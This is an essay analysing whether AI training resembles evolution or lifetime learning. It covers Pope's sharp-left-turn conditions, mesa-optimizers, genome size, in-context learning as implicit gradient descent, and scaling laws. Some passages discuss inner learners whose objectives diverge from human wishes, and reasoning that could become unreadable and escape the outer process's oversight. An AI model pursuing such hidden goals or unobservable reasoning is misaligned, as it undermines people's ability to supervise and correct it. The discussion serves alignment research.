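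For AI training to repeat the human takeoff by the same mechanism, Pope says, a developer would have to do the following:

- create an inner learner whose own objective makes no mention of what people want;
- give it around a billion times more optimization power than the outer process;
- let it run with no supervision, limits or interference from the outer process.

Pope thinks no sane developer would nest training this way, even one who cared only about capability. Researchers who tried nested training found that a heavy inner loop wastes compute. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly, used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop. The best use of a fixed amount of compute is generally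 one large training run, with small models to help choose its settings.

Pope also doubted that OpenAI spent as much compute on tuning GPT-4 as on its final run. Denain and Wu's figures for 2024 suggest a larger share than he assumed. Their total for research and development covers much more than tuning, but even if OpenAI could have put all of it into final runs, those runs would have grown only about tenfold. That is far less than a billionfold, so his main point still holds.

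Pope's account of biology is easier to dispute. Other animals also pass things on outside their genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers inherit dams. If many species can partly avoid losing what they learn when they die, that loss can't be the whole explanation for why only one species took off. Something about human brains or human groups must have made transmission unusually good, and Pope's count doesn't identify it.

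One reader of the essay later asked whether very long chains of reasoning on hard problems come close to meeting Pope's conditions. Another replied that training can reward the contents of the reasoning, while evolution cannot write what an animal saw into its offspring's genes. A model also keeps its weights after each chain instead of starting again from random ones.

Pope also uses the match between training and lifetime learning to argue against the evolution analogy that Hubinger and colleagues made standard. In a common version of the analogy, evolution trained humans in one environment, and they now pursue goals other than reproduction in a different one. Pope objects that each brain learns from its own surroundings, so ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs of nearly the same code on different data. This objection removes one piece of evidence about how models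 behave when their inputs change. It does not show that they behave well, and the example of the maze with red doors does not depend on evolution.

### What fits in a genome

The genome is too small to list a brain's connections, as Zador calculated, but a model's weights list all of its connections. This difference is an argument for comparing training with lifetime learning rather than with evolution. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Karpathy that evolution had to fit everything into three gigabytes of DNA, whereas a model's weights are its brain. Evolution therefore seemed to Patel more like a search for the learning algorithm.

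Patel's figure counts one byte per letter of the genome. At two bits per letter, the total is 0.75 GB, which agrees with Byrnes's figure of under 1 GB. The table compares this total with the weights of language models, at the common 16 bits per weight, and with the roughly 100 trillion synapses Byrnes gives for the neocortex, assuming one bit each.

| | Gigabytes | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
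| Human genome | 0.75 | 1 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 64 | 85 |
| A model with a trillion weights | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| 100 trillion synapses | 12,500 | 17,000 |

Byrnes first used the synapse count to argue that people learn almost all of their knowledge within their lifetimes. He later added a correction that the number of synapses is not the amount of stored information, because 100 trillion synapses arranged in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks "almost all" holds on very conservative assumptions, but he doesn't give the calculation.

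The human genome holds at most six billion bits, and much of it has nothing to do with brains. If genes supplied even half of what an adult brain stores, the brain could store no more than 12 billion bits, or about one bit for every 8,000 synapses. That seems very low for a brain that holds a language, thousands of faces and a lifetime of places, though nobody has measured how much it actually stores.

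The correction also applies to models. Many weights are redundant, so the size of a weights file is only an upper limit on what the model has learned. Shuvaev and colleagues' photograph network kept most of its skill under 92-fold compression, which is about the ratio of Olmo 3's size to the genome's. A gap of this size therefore doesn't rule out inherited skill, at least for networks that sort pictures into ten kinds. The argument is much stronger for a brain's synapses than for a medium-sized language model, and a model with fewer than about 375 million weights would fit in the genome.

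### AI companies in the part of evolution

Scott Alexander's 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten also starts from the storage limit. The genome can't contain the words of a child's native language or its mother's face. It also omits things that might have fitted, such as how to walk, because they aren't worth the space. Evolution instead gave people algorithms that learn from experience, and Alexander considers predictive coding the most powerful of these. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its synapses when it is wrong.

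AI companies faced the same choice as evolution. They could not write down everything a model should know, so they gave it a learning algorithm. The most powerful one was next-token prediction. The companies optimize for profit the way evolution optimizes for reproduction. One level down, the model predicts tokens the way the brain predicts sensations.

Alexander uses these levels to argue against the claim that language models are "just" next-token predictors. A person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction or what they will sense next, though both shaped their brain. Likewise, a model's internal processes don't have to look like guesses about the next word. He cites work at Anthropic on how its model Claude determines where a line of text should end. Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position on a spiral-shaped curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the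 line width by rotating such curves.

The pairing makes the point clearly, but parts of it are loose. Predictive coding is a theory, and Alexander calls its match with next-token prediction very close but not exact. The comparison also puts AI companies in evolution's place in the sequence, although they work by quite different means and with far more information. Selection has only one score per life to act on, whereas a company's engineers can read a model's answers, examine its internal workings and change one part of the recipe for a stated reason.

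### Evolving a network that learns faster

If evolution's contribution is a good learner, it should be possible to evolve one on a computer and watch its learning curve. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tried this with small networks. Each network in a population inherited starting weights and then trained by gradient descent. The program scored the networks after this training and chose the best as parents, which in effect selected for the ability to learn. The children inherited their parents' starting weights with random noise added, but nothing their parents had learned.

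One task was to link items to their attributes, such as a canary to its ability to fly. Midler and Pan Vazquez ran 4,000 generations, with 100 passes through the data in each lifetime. The loss never improved during evolution and at times got worse. They then trained networks from different generations until each one mastered the task. Unevolved networks needed 1,597 passes on average, and those from the last generation needed 148.

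The order of learning changed too. An ordinary network learns the broadest distinctions first, such as plants versus animals, then birds versus fish, and then the individual items. Networks from early generations kept this order. In networks from the middle of the run, the first two steps merged into one, and in late ones the distances between categories hardly changed during training. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the evolved network kept the pole up for about 5 steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than an untrained one. But it chose between left and right as successful networks did more often than chance would explain.

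So the evolved networks had inherited something that made them learn about ten times faster, though it did not show in their scores, much as the lifetime reading would predict. Biologists call the underlying idea the Baldwin effect, in which learning affects which animals survive and so steers evolution, without any learned trait passing into the genes. But with 100 networks in each generation, evolution used about 40 million passes to save each later learner roughly 1,450, so it would reduce total computation only after some 28,000 learners. That many learners is realistic for a species but not for a company that trains a few large models a year.

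The journal eLife published *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* in 2026 without revisions, together with two critical reviews. The first reviewer found the inheritance implausible because a real genome can't carry a full set of weights. The lifetime reading rests on that same limit. The reviewer also asked for a control without selection, in which a network trains a little, receives some noise and trains again. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much selection contributed. Each network also evolved for a single task, whereas evolution prepares animals for a range of problems.

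The second reviewer doubted that the method was new. Hinton and Nowlan had already evolved starting points without passing on what was learned, and ES-MAML, a 2020 relative of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, also has an evolutionary outer loop around gradient descent. The reviewer thought the results would depend heavily on settings such as the length of each lifetime. The reviewer also suggested a simpler explanation for the odd learning curves. Evolution may have pushed the network's representations of all the items apart, which would leave gradient descent an easier problem with no hierarchy to discover.

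These criticisms limit what the experiment can show about brains, but it is still useful to compare it with Shuvaev and colleagues' work. Their networks for classifying photographs started out skilled but learned no faster than others, whereas Midler and Pan Vazquez's networks started with no skill and learned much faster. A network can inherit skill or the ability to learn, depending on what the outer loop selects for, and nature may select for both.

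### Instincts and copies

The most obvious problem with the lifetime reading is that animals are born knowing how to do things. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy gives the example of a zebra that runs after its mother a few minutes after birth, an ability he says is "baked in". Byrnes agrees that animals are born with instincts, some of them impressive, but denies that they are born with any knowledge, by which he means a web of connected concepts that supports prediction and planning. This distinction is fair for humans, but it matters less for a newborn zebra, whose life depends on a skill it didn't learn.

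In his theory of the brain, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explained to Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), evolution built instincts into a "steering subsystem", chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. This subsystem has its own crude senses, and one part of it can detect faces and threats without any training. When something small and dark moves quickly towards the body, the subsystem triggers a flinch and lowers the reward. The learning parts of the brain learn to predict the flinch using everything the person knows, so in time even the words "there's a spider on your back" will trigger it.

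This fits Byrnes's table quite well, because a code repository also contains a reward function. But pretraining has only one simple objective, predicting the next token, whereas Marblestone suspects that evolution gave different parts of the brain a great many objectives, which switch on at different ages and so form a curriculum. If he is right, a brain inherits far more guidance about what to learn than a language model's code provides, and the model has to get that guidance from its data. A language model also begins from random weights, with none of the reflexes that a foal or a baby has. It therefore starts with less than any animal does, which makes the comparison with a lifetime imperfect.

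Adults also keep learning. Byrnes compares a person who can't to an amnesiac, and a released model with fixed weights is closer to that condition. So the bottom row of his table fits a finished Pac-Man program better than it fits a human adult.

A model's weights do not die as a brain does. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a 2025 essay that summarises Pope's argument, compares current training to "a single, continuous lifetime". The comparison is accurate for one model, but developers can copy its weights exactly and continue training from any copy, as the Olmo 3 team did when it made two versions from one pretrained base. Organisms copy only their genomes this way. The weights therefore resemble an adult's synapses in content but are passed on like genes.

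Pope acknowledges that developers usually train a new model from scratch, but he argues that little is lost because each new leading model uses several times more compute than the one before. Some training data now comes from earlier models. Pope compares this to human culture, although he expects a smaller jump from it than culture gave humans. However, a developer can pretrain a model once and run as many copies as it can afford, whereas every child has to learn to speak for itself.

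## The case for matching training with evolution

Under the lifetime interpretation, a model in training corresponds to a child growing up. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman argues that the two are too different for this comparison to be right. He instead compares gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning.

### Slow weights and quick contexts

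Buckman starts from four differences between a person who is learning and a network in training:

- A network trains first and works afterwards, while people have no such division.
- Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than a fluent person ever sees.
- People can pick up a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples. Fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on a narrower task, needs a large dataset, and reinforcement learning needs a vast amount of trial and error.
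- Fine-tuning on one skill can wreck another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. People's skills fade but don't suddenly vanish.

In Buckman's view, these differences are no longer puzzling if training is compared to evolution. Like training, evolution came first and was a long process, compressing the experience of countless ancestors into DNA over billions of years. It is also slow to take in anything new, and it can forget. One reader's example of forgetting was that our ancestors lost the ability to breathe under water after Tiktaalik, an early fish-like animal, left the sea. Human learning and in-context learning both happen in real time, on one brain or a fairly small number of processors, and can produce a new skill quickly.

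Measurements support his point about the number of examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, fine-tuned LLaMa-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on four text-classification tasks. Its accuracy was between 36% and 49% with eight examples and between 65% and 75% with 512. In most of their comparisons, the same model did better when it read the few examples in its context instead of being fine-tuned on them.

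A blogger, gibipara92, had made a similar case in 2021, in reply to the common complaint that a neural network needs thousands of examples to recognise dogs while a two-year-old needs only two. gibipara92 argues that the child has also seen millions of dogs through the eyes of his ancestors, since those who couldn't learn to recognise dogs quickly were eaten by wolves. On this view, pretraining does for a network what evolution did for the child, so a fair comparison starts only after both. gibipara92 grants that pretraining and evolution work in almost entirely different ways, and claims only that they have the same role of distilling a lot of experience into an efficient learner.

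This counts the ancestors' experience generously, because nothing they saw entered their genes and selection depended only on who left offspring. A two-year-old has also spent two years looking at things other than dogs. Some of the child's speed at learning must come from evolution, but we can't tell how much from the two dogs.

Buckman gives a reason to doubt his own analogy. Large language models already have more parameters than human DNA could hold, and a model at the start of a session can do far more than a newborn baby. He suggests that developers may be storing more in weights than biology stored in DNA. One reader replied that parameter counts are high only because developers use dense layers, which suit the hardware, and that the "real" model inside is probably much smaller. This may answer the point about parameter counts, since Shuvaev and colleagues' networks also still worked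 after being heavily compressed. But compression doesn't explain why a model can translate French and write programs at the start of a session, when no baby inherits either skill.

### Fitting a line with fixed weights

Buckman's pairing works only if a network can learn after its weights stop changing. *When Context Sticks* (2026) traces this idea to the 2020 GPT-3 paper, which described in-context learning as an inner loop within the outer loop of gradient descent.

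A small calculation shows how a fixed formula can do this. Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to find the partner of 3. The rule is to double the number, so the answer is 6. Ordinary gradient descent would fit y = wx, starting from w = 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, its slope at w = 0 is −(1×2 + 2×4)/2 = −5. A learning rate of 0.3 moves w to 1.5, so the prediction for 3 becomes 4.5.

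A transformer, the architecture of most large language models, can get the same number without any w. For each earlier token, an attention layer multiplies a "query" from the current token by a "key" from the earlier one, then adds the earlier token's "value" to the current token, weighted by that product. Here the query is 3, the keys are 1 and 2, and the values are 2 and 4. The layer also subtracts the fitted part from the values of the two pairs, which leaves errors of 0.5 and 1 for the next layer to work on.

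| | Gradient descent | Attention with a fixed factor of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| One step or layer | w = 1.5, prediction 4.5 | 0.15 × (3×1×2 + 3×2×4) = 4.5 |
| Two steps or layers | w = 1.875, prediction 5.625 | 4.5 + 0.15 × (3×1×0.5 + 3×2×1) = 5.625 |

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that this works for any such regression problem, provided that the attention layer omits the softmax, a step that normally turns the weightings into proportions. They then tested whether training finds these weights by itself. In most of their experiments each task consisted of ten examples, with ten numbers as the input and one as the output, generated by a new random rule. The network never saw the same task twice.

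A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate. It also failed in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. Similar predictions could come from different algorithms, so von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights directly. After they corrected for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones didn't raise the loss. Networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

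When x and y arrived as separate tokens, training took about ten times longer. A two-layer network then matched one step of gradient descent, apparently by using its first layer to copy each pair into a single token. With softmax, the results were similar but the match was less close.

Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimizers, a term introduced by Hubinger and colleagues, because the networks reduce an error of their own while they run. That error measures how poorly they fit the examples in the context, so the inner goal is close to the outer one, and there is no sign here of the divergence that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Von Oswald and colleagues worked with small networks and simple regression, and expected their findings to explain only part of in-context learning.

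### Do real language models work this way?

Shen and colleagues object that a transformer's ability to run gradient descent is not evidence that models trained on ordinary text do so. The networks in the regression experiments were trained only on regression problems, so their inputs were always a list of pairs followed by a question. The hand-built weights also differ from those in real models. For vectors as long as LLaMa-7B's, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. The construction depends on the number of examples too. The factor of 0.15 in the calculation above is right for two pairs, but three pairs would need 0.1, and it is unclear how a network with fixed weights would switch between them.

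Shen and colleagues also argue that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch does not. They put eight examples into LLaMa-7B's context in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied much more than those of copies fine-tuned with SGD or Adam. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis, though they could not check every part of the network for a hidden model that learns by gradient descent.

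Researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn, even for regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which needs fewer steps because it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take a more general approach. They ask what change in the weights would have had the same effect as the context. Suppose attention passes the number 3 to the next layer without the context and 4 with it, and that layer multiplies by a weight of 2. The context raises the output from 6 to 8. A model that had never seen the context would also give 8 if its weight were 2⅔. In a real layer W is a matrix, and the smallest change that does the job is

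ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where a is the output of attention without the context and a′ is the output with it. In the toy case this gives 2 × 1 × 3 / 9 = ⅔. The change is a matrix of rank 1, the simplest kind, which can alter the layer's response in only one direction.

The model never calculates this ΔW. Dherin and colleagues call it implicit, meaning that the output is the same as if the weights had been updated. They also show that the updates from successive tokens have the form of gradient descent, but they add that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way, and that their result holds even for a network with random weights. The form alone therefore isn't evidence of learning. Their comparisons with fine-tuning on linear tasks are better evidence, since they report that the implicit updates follow the real ones closely.

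According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the mechanism of in-context learning is still an open question. Matching training with evolution doesn't require that mechanism to be gradient descent, just as brains probably don't learn by natural selection. Buckman relies on the two processes being different, since he argues that models can learn from a few examples in context, where gradient descent needs hundreds. His pairing does require in-context learning to acquire something the weights did not already contain.

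### Learning through activity alone

Networks other than transformers also adapt this way. *Nested Learning* (2025) argues that researchers have limited in-context learning too narrowly to transformers that predict the next token, and defines it as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, whatever the model's design.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) found an earlier case in recurrent networks, which take one input at a time and carry a running state forward. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, they trained such networks with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and found, in seven experiments, that the networks' activity had come to carry out a second one. The second algorithm can differ from the first in arbitrary ways, and it exploits regularities in the network's training tasks.

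The design of a later model, in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, shows why this happens. The network makes 500 choices in a session, and after each one it receives only that choice and its outcome. Its weights stay fixed until the session ends, so they can't record which choices have led to reward, and the network does well only if its activity carries this information. The updates between sessions favour weights that produce such activity.

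*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to the brain. It proposes that dopamine, a chemical that signals reward, gradually adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, until the region can run a faster learning algorithm through its activity alone. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026), Sun, Comrie and colleagues recorded from this region in rats as they learned a foraging rule in which food ran out at a place and later returned. The patterns of activity changed systematically as the rats learned how to learn the task. This fits the theory, but such recordings don't establish that fast learning happens without changes to the connections.

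This work supports half of Buckman's case by showing that slow changes to weights can produce a fast learner that needs no further weight changes. But in Wang and colleagues' theory, the slow process is dopamine acting on synapses during one animal's life. If their network is the best biological match for in-context learning, then gradient descent corresponds to slow lifetime learning, in-context learning corresponds to fast lifetime learning, and evolution is a separate third process.

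### Knowing the answer and solving the problem twice

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes doubted that training would produce a powerful inner learner, partly because the more a model already knows, the less it gains by learning. Developers can reward knowledge alone with a closed-book quiz, but Byrnes couldn't see how to reward learning alone.

The regression experiments avoid this problem. Every task has a new random rule that the network can't know in advance, so it can lower its loss only by using the examples. Training on ordinary text creates a weaker incentive of the same kind. A model can't know the names in an unpublished novel or the prices in a private list beforehand, but it predicts the later lines better if it uses the earlier ones. Pretraining thus rewards some learning from context, mostly the kind that fits new details into familiar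 patterns.

Research on language models supports this picture. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, analysed a model whose pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks. They proved that such a model can learn these tasks efficiently from examples in its context, but found that it does so mostly by identifying which task it faces. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models can learn truly new tasks in context but struggle to overcome preferences acquired in pretraining. Byrnes's concern therefore looks right about the balance between knowing and learning, but too strong if it implies that models learn nothing new in context.

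Byrnes's other reason is that developers would have to solve the core problem of AGI twice. Suppose a system has to reconcile two claims that seem to conflict: that demand curves usually slope down, and that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages. A person uses the same learning ability to do this whether they are studying or answering a question at work. On the evolution reading, gradient descent does it during training and stores the result in the weights. During use, an algorithm that nobody designed has to do it, and it stores the result in activations, the temporary numbers a model computes as it runs. Byrnes thought one solution was more likely than two, and that developers with a good outer algorithm would keep it running while people used the system.

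But people don't have to design both solutions. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the researchers supplied the tasks, and a standard optimizer found the learning algorithm. gibipara92 points out that GPT-3, the best artificial example of learning to learn at the time, came from plain next-token prediction. Byrnes's argument therefore means that training has to achieve more, but it adds much less to what engineers have to invent. The argument remains strong if the inner learner has to be as good as gradient descent at building up knowledge over years. Fitting ten numbers doesn't test this.

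Byrnes expected a learner found by search to run inefficiently because it has to build everything from the operations that the architecture provides. For example, a network that multiplies matrices might need a working memory and have to imitate one inefficiently with multiplications, even though the computer already has fast memory. He made an exception for algorithms that suit the architecture. Fitting a line suits it because it takes only products and sums, so the regression results are weak evidence that training would find other kinds of learner in an efficient form.

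### Longer contexts and chains of thought

Byrnes doubted that GPT-3 could keep expanding its knowledge without further training, if only because its context was finite. Context windows have since grown enough to test whether their size was the main obstacle.

*CL-bench* (February 2026) measures learning from context with 1,899 tasks across 500 contexts. Experts wrote the tasks to require knowledge absent from pretraining, such as unfamiliar rule systems and procedures. The contexts average 10,400 tokens, several times GPT-3's limit, and reach 65,000. In the original tests, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.1 was already far more capable than the model Byrnes had in mind.

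*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) followed in July with a study of the same benchmark, which found that twelve methods for helping models use a context brought only limited gains over putting the whole text in the prompt. The study also traced items in the task specifications to their sources and found 95.5% of them in the task or its context, most stated explicitly. If so, the models usually had the information they needed but failed to use it. A larger context removes the limit Byrnes named but does not produce the open-ended learning he wanted.

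Chains of thought come closer to his description. He wanted a system that learns something in the first half of its work on a question and needs it in the second half. He said that people do this and GPT-3 did not. A reasoning model writes its intermediate results into its own context, so it can settle the puzzle about minimum wages early in a chain and build on the answer thousands of tokens later.

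Reinforcement learning on these chains also makes the outer loop more like evolution. On a mathematics problem, a program may check only the final answer, so a long chain gets a single score, much as an animal's number of offspring is a single score for its life. The chain is then discarded, and only a slight change in the weights remains. This training also weakens Byrnes's first objection, because when the model doesn't know the answer to a problem, it is rewarded for working it out.

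In an online discussion, one commenter quoted Pope's conditions for a sudden leap in ability and asked whether extremely long chains of thought pretty much met them. A chain that searches for a proof can have an objective that doesn't refer to what people want. But it falls well short on the amount of optimization, because Pope's condition requires the inner process to do billions of times more than the outer one. If every token of a 100,000-token chain counts as one inner update, the chain makes 100,000 of them for each update to the weights, which is more than 10,000 times below Pope's figure for a human life. These counts are crude, since a token may do more or less than one of the brain's updates, but with a gap that large, the chain isn't close to meeting the condition.

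Long chains also fail Pope's condition that nothing supervises the inner learner because, as another commenter replied, training can act on the chain's contents. Backpropagation adjusts the weights behind the steps the model took, and developers can also reward or penalise the steps themselves. The same commenter expected developers to give up readable reasoning eventually, because human language isn't the best medium for every problem. That would make the steps harder for people to judge, and the inner process would then look more like a life that the outer process can't observe.

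### What remains when the context ends

In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so what a model learns in a session is lost when the session ends. This is compatible with matching training to evolution, because an animal's learning also disappears when it dies, and its offspring start again from the genes. A new session corresponds to a new birth, although every session starts with the same weights, much as identical twins start with the same genes.

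The difficulty for this comparison is learning within a lifetime. A person who learns to swim at ten can still swim at fifty without keeping the lessons in mind, because the lessons changed their synapses. A model has a lesson only as long as the text, or a summary of it, stays in the context, where it competes for space with everything else. Dherin and colleagues found that the weight change that would imitate a context is different for each token the model processes, and that none of these changes persists. They also describe a way to approximate these changes with one fixed patch to the weights, which would let a model drop the prompt and keep some of its effect. Developers can also fine-tune a model on what it read or wrote during use, but then the model learns by gradient descent, with the slowness and forgetting that Buckman complained of. Natural selection has no equivalent way to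 put one animal's experience into the genome.

Animals therefore have three places to keep information where a released model has two.

| In an animal | How long it lasts | Counterpart on the evolution reading |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Many generations | Weights |
| Synapses | Up to a lifetime | None after release |
| Activity of neurons | While the activity continues | Activations |

In Buckman's analogy, the context stands for both the second and third rows. It fits the third well, as the recurrent networks show. But most of what a person knows belongs in the second row, and a language model keeps such knowledge, including vocabulary, geography and how to write a program, in its weights, which correspond to the genes in the analogy.

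## Pretraining as a mixture, and the gap in data between people and models

A pretrained model's weights hold both facts, which people learn during their lives, and the ability to learn from context, which people owe partly to evolution. Dario Amodei and Andrej Karpathy both think pretraining does some of the work of evolution and some of the work of lifetime learning, though they divide the work differently.

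In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that a human brain begins with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, whereas a language model begins as random weights. Pretraining has to make up for that, so he placed it "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution", and he put reinforcement learning there too. He described evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reactions as points on a scale. The stages of a language model fall between these points, so none has an exact counterpart in biology.

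Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". He told Patel that engineers don't know how to run evolution, but they can train a network to imitate internet documents, which gets it to a point where reinforcement learning can work. At OpenAI he worked on a program meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks the project came far too early, because a program that clicks at random almost never earns a reward to learn from. Developers now build such programs on top of language models.

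Patel objected that evolution gives animals an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does two things. It gives the network knowledge, and it also develops internal circuits for things like learning from context. Only the circuits resemble what evolution provides. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it when they are given something unlike the internet, and he wants researchers to find a way to remove it while keeping what he calls the "cognitive core".

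### A million times more text

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 times the human figure at 10 trillion and a million times at 200 trillion. Amodei calls the difference a genuine puzzle, though he guesses that it doesn't matter in practice. On the mixed reading, models use much of this text to catch up with what people inherit, which would explain the difference.

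If so, the gap should shrink after pretraining, and a model should then need about as much data as a person to learn something new. Patel argues that it needs far more. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, even one as ordinary as polishing a Word document, while an educated person can learn another programming language with far less teaching. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel also repeats his point that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network, and suggests that evolution instead found good settings and learning objectives.

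When Patel raised the point about skills in the interview, Amodei answered that such training does not aim to cover every skill. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise too as its tasks become more varied. He added that models given a long context are already very good at adapting within it.

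So the result of the test depends on which kind of later learning one measures. A model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its context, but learning through changes to its weights usually takes many examples, as Shen and colleagues found when they fine-tuned LLaMa-7B. A calculation by Patel may help explain the difference. Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token. Its temporary record of its context grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares information in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and information in the context to working memory.

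This pattern fits the view of pretraining as evolution, in which the weights correspond to genes and should change slowly. It is harder to reconcile with the view that pretraining leaves the weights like a newborn's synapses, because a child's synapses change quickly after birth.

### What a larger network would save

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel counts 100 trillion synapses against roughly 5 trillion weights in a leading model. Perhaps, then, models need so much text only because they are small. Patel rejects this on the basis of the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs and named after the model they built with it:

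L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of a network with N weights after training on D tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a network with 1% more weights can train on only about 1% less text. The extra weights lower the second term by α per cent, and the missing text raises the third by β per cent. The loss is therefore lowest when these two effects are equal:

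α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At that point, the second term is β/α times the third. Now suppose the network has unlimited weights, so that the second term disappears. To end with the same loss as before, the third term can grow until it equals the old sum of the two, which is 1 + β/α times its old value. Since this term shrinks as D^β grows, the amount of text can fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Researchers usually find that α and β are close, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes. The second and third terms are then about equal, so removing one allows the other to double without changing their sum. Since β is about a third, doubling the data term means cutting the text by a factor of 2³ = 8.

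| Source of the constants | α | β | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |

The second row comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied that about 70 tokens per weight would be best, but the corrected ones agree with the 20 that Chinchilla used. The third row comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used a different collection of text and set α and β equal. All three rows support Patel's figure of about ten, which if anything is slightly generous.

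But the calculation assumes that the developer began with the best balance of weights and text. Many developers deliberately use far more text than that, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Most of the avoidable loss then comes from having too few weights, so adding weights saves more text. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with unlimited weights could match Llama 3's 70-billion-weight model with about 1/33 of the text. It would still need some 460 billion tokens, about 2,300 times a person's 200 million.

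Most of the saving in text comes well before the number of weights becomes infinite. By the same formula, a network with 100 trillion weights could match Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, on 6.6 times less text, but training it would take about 215 times as much compute.

The formula is also being applied here far outside the range of the experiments behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks of up to about 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The formula also treats all text of a given kind as equally useful, although Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which better text lowered the ideal number of tokens per weight. And its measure of success is loss in predicting text, a task people are not especially good at. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern points out that even GPT-2 seems to beat people at it. Patel concludes that humans are on "a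 different scaling curve altogether". His calculation does show that extra weights alone won't let a model of the present kind match its current loss on a person's share of text. But placing people on another curve would require a measure on which they do better than models, and the formula doesn't cover such measures.

Gwern bets that the law breaks down for very large networks trained differently. He suggests training a network of more than 10 trillion weights, perhaps more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears. The learning rate would repeatedly rise and fall, and heavy penalties would discourage memorisation. He bases the idea on grokking, in which a small network memorises a set of sums and then, after much more training, suddenly finds the general rule. He calls the proposal speculative and has no results from a network of that size. If he is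 right, the brain's advantage comes from its size and the way it trains during one life, and evolution contributes less than it does under the mixed reading.

### Whether the comparison is fair

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, makes the fullest case that the gap is mostly an illusion. It argues that a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already had nearly two decades of pretraining in seeing and moving. The brain, with about 150 trillion synapses, is also some 15 times larger than the rumoured size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On this account, evolution could enlarge the brain, though a larger brain uses more energy, but it could not give an animal more than a lifetime of data, so the best available option was a huge network trained on little data.

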